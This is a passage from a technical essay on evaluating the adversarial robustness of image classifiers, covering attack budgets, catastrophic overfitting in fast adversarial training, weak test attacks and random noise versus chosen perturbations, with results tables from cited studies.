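An attack can also differ from the one a classifier was trained against in how its limit measures distance. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports tests of defences fine-tuned for a limit on the change to each pixel. One of them, ADBM, kept 63 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a Euclidean limit of 1, and 50 per cent under a limit of 12 on the sum of all the changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) proposes a broader test with 23 types of perturbation on six data sets, all of them synthetic.

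### What the curve of a fixed classifier leaves open

A fixed network's accuracy curve depends only on how far the correctly classified inputs lie from that network's decision boundary. The curve cannot show which classifier would be best at another attack budget.

In the vanishing island example, a classifier built for a budget of 0.09 flags everything from −0.19 to 0.19. Its accuracy under attack is 72 per cent at a budget of 0.09, 68 per cent at 0.10 and 64 per cent at 0.11. This steady decline does not reveal that the best classifier changes at 0.10 from flagging an island to flagging nothing. A defender who retrained at 0.11 would have 70 per cent accuracy under attack, but the new classifier would catch no malicious inputs.

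A large drop in one network's accuracy between two attack budgets also doesn't show that a network retrained at the larger budget would have a very different boundary. In the Gaussian game with 10,000 features, the error rose from 0.001 to 0.5 while the best classifier's weights stayed the same.

### Networks retrained at each budget

To test strategy stability, a researcher would have to retrain at neighbouring budgets and count the inputs on which the classifiers disagree. *SORA* (2026) does part of this. It compares four fast training methods on CIFAR-10, retrains a network at each of four budgets, and apparently tests each network at the budget used in training. The table shows accuracy under attack.

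| Training method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 66% | 49% | 38% | 29% |
| SORA | 67% | 49% | 37% | 27% |
| MultiGrad | 66% | 43% | 37% | 0% |
| ATAS | 62% | 42% | 12% | 9% |

The first two methods decline smoothly, but their classifiers still change substantially. Without an attack, the N-FGSM networks are right on 79 per cent of images when trained at 8/255 and 69 per cent when trained at 12/255, so they must disagree on at least a tenth of the images. Random variation between runs is too small to explain this gap. Equal accuracy would not show that two networks were similar, because they could still disagree on many images.

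N-FGSM still reaches 29 per cent accuracy under attack at the budget where MultiGrad falls to zero. If that score is reliable, a better classifier exists at that budget and MultiGrad failed to find it, so MultiGrad's fall may not reflect a jump in the value of the game. Meanwhile, MultiGrad's accuracy without an attack rose slightly, from 73.5 to 74.9 per cent.

This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) defines it as an abrupt collapse to near-zero robustness during training against a single-step attack that takes little compute, while accuracy on unattacked data stays high. It is hard to notice during training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the network kept resisting the training attack but lost its resistance to all other attacks within about 75 batches of data.

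A running average of the network's weights stayed robust throughout that collapse. The paper's remedy is to monitor robustness on validation data and restore the averaged weights when robustness drops by more than a set amount. With this safeguard and an improved training method, none of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed. The networks kept about 50 per cent accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four test attacks.

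### When the test attack is too weak

The worst-case error in the theory allows for every change within the budget, but a practical test finds only some of the harmful ones, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak test.

*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of test can matter. It compares a single adversarially trained network with mixtures of networks, the practical counterpart of the mixed equilibria in the earlier section. The two tests in the table search for harmful changes in different ways. The last column counts an image as correct only if it is classified correctly under both tests.

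| Classifier on CIFAR-10 | First test | Second test | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 49.7% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Two networks, method of Pinot and colleagues | 53.3% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| Four networks, method of Xie and colleagues | 52.1% | 50.1% | 49.4% |

The two-network mixture was trained with the same measure of loss that the first test uses. The mixture beats the single network by 3.6 points on that test but is 2.6 points worse on both tests together. A defender who ran only the first test would therefore have chosen the weaker classifier. The four-network mixture keeps its advantage on both tests.

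A weak test can also make accuracy appear to decline smoothly. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that the accuracy of its defended image classifier fell gradually from 76 per cent at an attack budget of 2/255 to 59 per cent at 20/255. The attacker in that test did not know about the defence, and the paper describes the figures as an upper bound on robustness.

### Random noise against chosen changes

Random noise is an even weaker test. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* compares it with deliberately chosen changes on four image collections. For each image whose classification a small chosen change could flip, the researchers tried 2,000 random changes, with sizes up to a multiple of the smallest chosen change that had worked. The last three columns give the share of these images for which at least one random change flipped the classification.

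| Image collection | Images vulnerable to a chosen change | Noise up to 2 times as large | Noise up to 5 times | Noise up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| Traffic signs | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50 network) | 94% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

On most images, then, these networks have prediction stability in the weaker, probabilistic sense but not in the strict one. The Gaussian game with 10,000 features shows why this can happen. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.03 in the harmful direction moves the classifier's score by 3 standard deviations. If each shift goes up or down at random, the shifts mostly cancel and the score typically moves by only 0.03 standard deviations.

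The paper proves a general version for a flat boundary. Suppose an input with d features lies at distance r from the boundary, and the noise is a random point in a ball of radius R around the input, where R is at least r. The probability that the noise flips the label is at most

½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so the flat-boundary formula predicts that even noise ten times as large as the distance to the boundary would succeed less than about once in ten million tries. In the experiment, noise succeeded within 2,000 tries on 41 per cent of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images. The boundaries of real networks must therefore curve, or pass closer to the images than the chosen changes suggested. The formula explains why noise is a poor test, but it underestimates how often noise succeeds.

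Adding large random noise to the training images was not much better as a defence. The CIFAR-10 networks lost a good deal of accuracy and remained almost as vulnerable to changes chosen by an attacker.
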